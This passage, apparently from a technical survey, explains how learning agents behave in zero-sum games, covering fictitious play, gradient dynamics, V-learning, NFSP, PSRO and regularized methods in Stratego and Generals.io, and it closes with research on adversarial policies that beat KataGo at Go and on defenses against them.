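where D is the sum of the two players' largest possible discounted totals. In two-state matching pennies with payoffs of ±1/2 and γ at 0.95, each player's largest total is 10, so D is 20 and the bound is about 1.28 million times ε. No player can gain more than 20 in that game, so the bound is informative only if the agents explore on fewer than one move in 64,000. The bound that Donmez and colleagues proved for learners that see less is far tighter, at 400ε for the same payoffs and discount factor, but their theorem doesn't cover this game.

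The agents' beliefs converge even though their moves don't. Each agent plays a deterministic best response at every step, so an opponent that knew its beliefs could win every round of matching pennies.

The result also depends on how fast each agent learns. In Sayin and Cetiner (2022), *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, the two agents know the rules but use different step sizes. Let d_α be the smaller step size divided by the larger for the beliefs, and d_β the same ratio for the tables. The proof works if γ ≤ d_α d_β. At γ = 0.95, it covers a 2% difference in both step sizes (0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96) but not a 3% difference in both (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94). This condition is sufficient, so learners that break it may still converge.

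Payoffs that are only nearly zero-sum cause a similar loss of precision. If the players' rewards sum to within d of zero and the agents know the rules, the table's error is eventually at most 12d at γ = 0.5 and at most 821d at γ = 0.95.

### Gradient ascent and its orbits

Gradient learners do not need a joint table. Each adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. Singh, Kearns and Mansour analyzed this rule in 2000 for one-state games with two actions per player, letting the step size shrink toward zero, and called it infinitesimal gradient ascent.

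In matching pennies, the slope of a player's expected payoff is 2(2y−1) for the matcher and −2(2x−1) for the opponent. If p = x − 1/2 and q = y − 1/2 measure how far each player is from a fair coin, the players follow

dp/dt = 4q and dq/dt = −4p.

These equations describe a circle around the equilibrium, so the strategies stay at a constant distance from it. Singh, Kearns and Mansour proved that in any two-action game, either the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to those of one. In matching pennies, only the average payoffs converge. With a finite step size of 0.01, the circle becomes an outward spiral that takes about 157 rounds per turn and widens by about 13% each turn until the probabilities hit 0 or 1.

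Bowling and Veloso's remedy, WoLF (win or learn fast), has a player learn quickly when losing and slowly when winning. A player is winning if its current strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would. In matching pennies, the equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average against any opponent, so exactly one player is winning whenever p and q are both nonzero.

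Suppose the loser learns twice as fast as the winner, the matcher starts with a fair coin, and the opponent favors heads by q₀. The matcher is winning, so it moves slowly toward heads, while the opponent moves quickly back toward an even mix. When the opponent reaches it, the matcher has moved only 0.71 q₀ from its own even mix, because the path is part of an ellipse instead of a circle. The roles then swap, and each further quarter turn shrinks the swing by the same factor, so a full turn leaves it at a quarter of its original size. In general, each full turn multiplies the swing by (winner's step size / loser's step size)².

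This calculation assumes that the players know the exact slopes and the equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso's proof covers two-action games with one state and infinitely small steps. Their practical version, which Bab and Brafman tested on small grids, learns a local Q-table from experience to estimate the slopes. It compares its current policy with the average of its past policies, which it uses as an estimate of the equilibrium. Nobody has proved that this version converges in zero-sum Markov games.

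### One slow player, one fast player

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves a result for gradient learners in zero-sum Markov games with any finite number of states. Play comes in episodes, each with some chance of ending after every step. After an episode, each player makes the actions it took more likely if its total reward was high, and less likely if it was low. Each player also explores on a small share of moves, and neither sees the other's actions.

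The players must agree in advance that one will learn much more slowly. For a target error of 0.1, the theorem's step sizes, ignoring constants, are 10⁻⁶ for the fast player and about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the slow player. The fast player then stays close to a best response to the slow player, and the slow player in effect improves its policy against a worst-case opponent.

In matching pennies, with exact gradients and a slow step 1/10,000 the size of the fast one, play settles into a long, thin loop. The slow player's probability of heads stays within 0.005 of one half, so an opponent can gain at most 0.01 per round from it on average. The fast player swings between always heads and always tails, so an opponent that knew its strategy could at times win every round.

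The guarantee is one-sided in the same way. The slow player's policies are nearly optimal on average over all episodes, but the guarantee doesn't cover the fast player's policy. To get good policies for both, one can train twice, swapping the roles the second time.

With several states, a player's value is not a concave function of its policy. Daskalakis and colleagues show that against a fixed opponent every local optimum is still global, as long as play reaches the important states often enough, so there are no poor local optima where gradient ascent could stop. The lack of concavity also rules out the usual fix for cycling, which is to average the policies. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Condon on turn-based games. If both players keep switching to best responses, play can cycle even when they know the exact values, but it converges if one player improves its policy gradually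 while the other always best-responds.

They also tried the extragradient method, in which both players learn at the same speed. Each player takes a trial step, measures the slope there, and then takes the real step from the starting point. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.01, the spiral shrinks by 12% per turn instead of widening by 13%. The method converged in their experiments with several small random games, but they could not prove that it converges, and they showed that the standard proof technique fails even for a game with one state. The gradient method that Wei and colleagues published in 2021 uses a related look-ahead step, gives both players the same step size and has a proven convergence rate.

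### V-learning

V-learning stores only the value of each state, not Q-values, because the value of an action in a game changes whenever the opponent's policy does (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *V-Learning*). A bandit algorithm chooses the actions. It uses only the payoffs of the actions it chose, and its regret stays low even if an adversary sets those payoffs.

The game consists of rounds of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. For every state and step of the round, the agent keeps a value estimate, a visit count and a separate bandit algorithm with its own policy. On the tth visit, the agent does the following:

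1. It draws an action from the current policy for that state and step.
2. It moves the value estimate a fraction (H+1)/(H+t) of the way toward the reward plus the next state's estimated value plus a bonus. The bonus shrinks with more visits and keeps the estimate optimistic, which encourages exploration.
3. It reports a loss to the bandit algorithm, which updates the policy. The loss is H minus the reward and the next state's value, divided by H.

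Suppose H is 10 and the agent visits a state for the 30th time at step 6, where its estimate is 4. It receives a reward of 1, the next state's estimate is 3.4 and the bonus is 0.2, which sum to a target of 4.6. The step size is 11/40, so the estimate rises to 4.165. The bandit algorithm receives a loss of 0.56.

If both agents run V-learning, both have low regret at every state and step. The earlier calculation for one-state games, applied from the last step of the round back to the first, then shows that their average play is close to an equilibrium of each stage game. Neither agent needs to see the other's actions.

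The output policy combines policies from throughout training, rather than using only the last one. To play it, an agent picks a past round at random and looks up its visits to the current state at this step before that round. It picks one of those visits at random, favoring recent ones, and plays the policy it used then. At the next step it repeats the lookup, starting from the round of that visit. The agent therefore has to store its past policies, and its choices at different steps depend on each other.

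For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues also describe a version whose output policy depends only on the state and the step. Its value estimates never increase, which is safe because all equilibria have the same value and the optimistic estimates stay above it with high probability. The output policy at each state is a weighted average of past policies, but to compute it, each agent must know when the other's estimate for that state last fell, so the agents have to communicate once after training.

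V-learning finds policies within ε of equilibrium after about H⁵SA/ε² rounds, where H is the number of steps in a round, S is the number of states, and A is the larger of the two players' action counts. The best joint-table method that Jin and colleagues cite needs about H³SAB/ε², where B is the smaller action count. With five actions each, V-learning's bound is H²/5 times the joint-table bound. For a soccer game cut off after 44 steps, which would leave out about 1% of the discounted total, that makes it almost 400 times as large. V-learning has the advantage when there are many actions or many players. With ten players and ten actions each, a joint table needs 10 billion entries per state, while each V-learner still handles only its own ten actions.

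V-learning does not need the game to keep returning to every state, because each round starts afresh. Games that never restart are harder. For these, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove a polynomial bound for independent learners. It requires only that some pair of policies keeps play visiting every state without settling into a fixed cycle. Two-state matching pennies meets this condition, because play does this when both players flip fair coins. Their learners replace softmax with a rule under which the probability of a bad action falls like the inverse square of its disadvantage instead of exponentially, so they keep exploring. However, the bound on the required play is very loose. For this game it grows as 1/ε⁵², where ε is the target error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

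### What each algorithm sees, stores and guarantees

The table includes Sayin and colleagues' decentralized Q-learning for comparison. Storage figures are for one player in Littman's soccer game. The last column refers to two-player zero-sum Markov games in which both players use the algorithm.

| Algorithm | Sees, besides the state and its own actions and rewards | Stores | Computes | Guarantee |
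|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | Nothing | Local table (3,800 entries) | Highest entry in a state | None |
| Minimax-Q | Opponent's actions; must know that the game is zero-sum | Joint table (19,000) | A linear program at each step | Gap of the policies in use goes to 0, apart from exploration |
| Two-timescale fictitious play | Opponent's actions | Joint table and beliefs (22,800) | Best response to the opponent's average play | Average play converges, or comes close if the agents must explore |
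| WoLF with a Q-table | Nothing | Local table, current policy and average policy (11,400) | Small shift toward the highest entry | None; the gradient version converges in one-state games with two actions each |
| Policy gradient with unequal steps | Nothing; players agree on who learns slowly | Policy (3,800) | Gradient step after each episode | Slow player's policies are nearly optimal on average |
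| V-learning | Nothing | Values and policies for each step of a round, plus all past policies | Bandit update at each step | Mixture of past policies gets within ε of equilibrium in about H⁵SA/ε² rounds |
| Decentralized Q-learning | Nothing | Local table, values and visit counts (5,320) | Softmax and a slow value update | Value estimates and averaged policies converge |

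## How do neural-network learners handle a learning opponent?

In the board game Stratego, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, and the pieces can start in more than 10^33 arrangements, according to *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). No table can hold an entry for each situation that could follow, so programs for such games instead use a neural network, which computes values or action probabilities from a description of the state.

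### What a network changes

Updating a Q-table changes one entry, whereas updating a neural network changes weights that all states share, so it also moves the estimates for other states. This lets the learner play sensibly in states it has never visited, but it can also spread errors. In two-state matching pennies, if the opponent favors heads in both states, agent 1's better immediate choice is heads in state A and tails in state B. A network that barely distinguishes the two states would learn the same preference for both.

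Deep Q-networks, the standard neural version of Q-learning, also store recent steps in a replay memory and train on random samples of it. This is harmless with a single agent, because the old steps came from the same environment as the new ones. But when the opponent is learning too, the old steps were played against a policy it has since changed.

Suppose a matcher with payoffs of 1 and 0 has a full replay memory of 200,000 steps against an opponent that showed heads 80% of the time. The opponent then switches to showing heads 30% of the time. After 50,000 more steps, three quarters of the memory is still old, so the average reward for heads in memory is 0.675 instead of 0.3. This average stays above one half until 120,000 new steps have come in. A table entry with a step size of 0.1 would fall to one half after about nine tries of heads.

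Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game as large as Stratego. A learner can only train an approximate one, which takes a complete reinforcement learning run. Methods built on best responses therefore need a lot of computation, and researchers can test the duality gap only by training challengers.

### Critics that see both players' actions

One remedy for stale data extends the joint Q-table to neural networks. During training, a network called the critic estimates Q(s,a,b) from both players' actions. Each player's policy uses only what that player can see, so the critic isn't needed once training ends.

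If the memory also records the opponent's action b, old steps remain correct. For example, if both players showed heads in state A, agent 1 scored and the game moved to B, the record of that step stays true whatever agent 2 does later. The critic's target also needs the players' next actions. The training program controls both players, so it can draw these actions from their current policies. The target therefore changes with those policies, unlike minimax-Q's target.

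Lowe, Wu and colleagues popularized centralized critics in 2017 with a method called MADDPG. In a simulated chase, predators trained with these critics touched prey trained without them 16.1 times per episode. When only the prey were trained with them, predators made 10.3 touches per episode. The experiment didn't measure how exploitable either kind of learner was.

This kind of critic fixes the data but doesn't stop the cycling. Even a perfect critic would give the two players only the exact gradients of their expected payoffs, and gradient learners with exact gradients circle the equilibrium in matching pennies. More recent programs have also done well without such a critic. Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program, Ataraxos, predicts the outcome of a game with the same network that picks its moves, using only what one player can see.

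### A second network for the average policy

Fictitious play relies on each player's average past behavior, which a table can store directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), in which a second network learns this average by imitation.

Each NFSP agent has a Q-network, which learns an approximate best response, and an average-policy network, which learns to copy the agent's past best responses. The agent plays 10% of its games with the Q-network and 90% with the average-policy network. Its opponents therefore mostly face an average policy, which changes slowly, so their replay memories of recent steps stay up to date for much longer.

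The two networks learn from different memories. In the experiments on Leduc poker, the Q-network's memory held the latest 200,000 steps. The other network's memory held 2 million of the agent's best-response moves, sampled so that every such move since the start of training was equally likely to be included. When Heinrich and Silver replaced this sample with a window of recent moves, learning diverged. A network that copies only recent best responses can follow the cycle instead of averaging over it.

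NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc poker, while common reinforcement learning methods diverged. In limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game, it performed nearly as well as the best programs of the time, which relied on human knowledge of the game.

However, fictitious play itself is slow. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran it with exact best responses and no neural networks on tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks and lose their turn if they pick an occupied square. After 512 rounds, its exploitability was still 0.29, where 1 is the maximum. Counterfactual regret minimization, a tabular method that keeps regret low separately in each situation a player can observe, reached 0.016.

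### Growing a population of opponents

The agents in Arslan and Yüksel's phased method respond only to each other's latest policies, which leads to an endless loop in matching pennies. Double oracle, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, avoids the loop by keeping every earlier policy:

1. Start with one policy per player.
2. Build a table of what each stored policy earns against each of the opponent's stored policies. This table is itself a one-state game, the metagame.
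3. Find an equilibrium of the metagame, which is a mixture of stored policies.
4. Train a best response to the opponent's mixture, add it to the population and return to step 2.

In rock, paper, scissors, suppose both players start with rock. The best response is paper, and in the metagame of rock and paper, both players always play paper at equilibrium. The best response to that is scissors. With all three actions stored, the metagame is the full game, and at equilibrium both players play each action a third of the time. No policy can beat this mixture, so the method stops.

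Policy space response oracles (PSRO; Lanctot et al., 2017) uses reinforcement learning for step 4 and estimates the metagame from sample games. With 20 policies per player and 1,000 games per pair, estimating the metagame alone takes 400,000 games. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that the number of policies needed can also grow exponentially with the number of states.

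Training against populations of agents nevertheless produced some of the best-known results of the following years. AlphaStar, which beat top human players of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, learned from human games and from playing in a league that included agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. A faster version of PSRO won up to 81% of its games against existing programs in Barrage, a small variant of Stratego.

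Some programs still train against populations of opponents. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026), for example, plays against a league of strong opponents so that it learns to exploit weak players while remaining hard to exploit. But recent evidence suggests that training against a population is unnecessary in many games.

### Regularized learning in Stratego

Softmax exploration damps cycles, but it leads to a Nash equilibrium only if the temperature falls. DeepNash, the Stratego program that Perolat and colleagues built, uses Regularized Nash Dynamics, which keeps the strength of the damping fixed.

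The method gives each player a reference policy ρ. When a player takes action a, which it chooses with probability π(a), the method subtracts η ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) from that player's payoff and adds the same amount to its opponent's. This penalizes moving away from the reference and keeps the game zero-sum. It also guarantees that the players' policies converge as they learn in the modified game. These policies become the new references, and the process repeats.

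Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Both players start with a reference policy that plays heads 99.9% of the time, and η is 0.2. The table shows the same calculation over three rounds.

| Round | Matcher's chance of heads after settling | Opponent's chance of heads after settling | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.896 | 0.263 | 1.27 |
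| 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The gap approaches zero even though η never falls, because the references move to the equilibrium. A larger η makes each round settle faster but keeps the players closer to their old references, so they may need more rounds.

DeepNash approximates this procedure with a neural network, moving to a new reference after a fixed number of learning steps. The network gives every legal move some probability, including bad ones, so Perolat and colleagues removed the least likely moves. In April 2022 the program won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's rankings. It won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. Perolat and colleagues didn't measure its exploitability, because that would require computing a best response.

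Ataraxos overtook DeepNash in 2025. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars, about 1/500 of the computing cost of DeepNash. Ataraxos uses strong regularization and large updates early in training, then reduces both together, instead of using moving references. Sokota and colleagues explain that, as in small games, updates that are too large for the amount of regularization lead to cycles or chaos. When they weakened the regularization too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then stopped learning, and it was often easy to exploit.

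Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses, so the match was a stricter test than ranked games against many people. But a person has far less chance of finding a flaw in 20 games than a challenger has when it trains on millions.

### Plain policy gradients with more exploration

Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had dismissed ordinary policy-gradient methods too early. These methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust a network's action probabilities directly, limit the size of each update and add a bonus for randomness. Earlier papers had mostly used them as weak baselines.

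The team wrote fast code to compute exact exploitability in five games, each with 6 to 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, compared with 936 in Leduc poker. They tested three policy-gradient methods against NFSP, PSRO, DeepNash's algorithm and ESCHER, which is based on counterfactual regret minimization. For each method and game, they tried 50 settings, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds. This came to 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

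None of the four specialized methods outperformed the policy gradients. NFSP and DeepNash's algorithm matched them in a few cases but were usually worse. In the four board games, PSRO's median exploitability was between 0.99 and 1, so a typical PSRO policy was about as exploitable as possible. Training each best response for longer didn't help, probably because it left time for fewer policies.

The amount of exploration mattered a great deal. The policy-gradient methods did best on average with a randomness bonus between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in widely used software range from 0 to 0.01. PPO with default settings would probably explore too little to damp the cycles.

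Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their games are similar and that they tested only one version of each specialized approach. All the methods also still seemed to be improving after 10 million steps. Even the policy gradients remained far from equilibrium. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, had an exploitability of about 0.14 in the version of hidden tic-tac-toe where a player who picks an occupied square may choose again. A tabular solver with access to the rules reached 0.0004 in 512 rounds.

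Theory had begun to support such methods a little earlier. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches a regularized equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The guarantee covers the best iterate, which may not be the latest policy.

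Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a program could reach the top of a large game by playing only its current self. In Generals.io, two players move armies at the same time on a map they can only partly see. The team trained a PPO agent for seven days on four GPUs, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. The agent ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

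The agent that played these games used a running average of the network's weights. Averaging weights isn't the same as averaging policies, because action probabilities aren't proportional to weights, but the averaged network beat the latest one at every checkpoint from the 4,000th training iteration on. Its average lead was 65 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves responses to opponents that the latest network no longer meets. Sokota and colleagues also found that networks with averaged weights played as well or better, and that their results varied less between runs.

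### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The ladder results and matches against champions show how well a program plays against opponents that weren't trained to beat it. By that standard KataGo, which learned Go through self-play, is superhuman. Wang and colleagues trained attackers to beat a frozen KataGo, and the attackers could query its network while planning their moves.

Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search and needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. They then forbade KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and captured it. Training this attacker took less than 14% of KataGo's training budget, and human experts could learn to use the same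 trick.

Both attackers lose to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the attackers, who beat KataGo.

The win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's duality gap. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an attacker that wins 97% of games averages 0.94 per game. If the attacker plays black and white equally often, the gap when KataGo plays both sides is at least 2 × 0.94 = 1.88. This is close to the maximum of 2, even though KataGo can beat every human.

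KataGo misjudges positions that its training rarely or never produced. A lack of randomness isn't the problem, as it is in matching pennies, because Go players take turns. Chen and colleagues cite the attacks on KataGo as evidence that single-agent learning algorithms are not always reliable in games.

### Three defenses

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses by training new attackers against each. In the first, which KataGo's developer had used since December 2022, a small share of self-play games started from positions that the ring attack produces. For the second, the team alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that Go programs normally use, in case the weakness came from convolutional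 networks.

In the table of results, the last column repeats the calculation above, and the search column gives the number of positions the program examined per move.

| Program | Search | New attacker's win rate | Gap is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% | 1.88 |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% | 0.88 |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 0.60 |
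| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 0.24 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% | 1.24 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 1.12 |

(The two rows for nine rounds of attack and defense use different attackers.)

Every defense left the program open to some version of the ring attack. At a lower search setting, the vision transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against it, so the convolutional network wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because if a program plays only copies of itself, the games may never expose the flaw in how it judges a group of stones.

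The defenses worked against attacks the program had already seen. After each round of the alternating method, KataGo beat the attacker it had just trained against more than 95% of the time with moderate search. But a new attacker succeeded by slightly changing the shape of the stones, which a person would have found no harder to handle. One such attacker used less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. It won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, and 4% when the program examined 4,096.

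An attacker's 42% win rate against KataGo does not prove that the gap is above zero, even though a program that plays Go this well should never lose to that attacker. KataGo's real gap at that setting could still be large.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's algorithm might find and remove such weaknesses during training, but they didn't test this. In their alternating method, finding the attacks already took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to defend against them.
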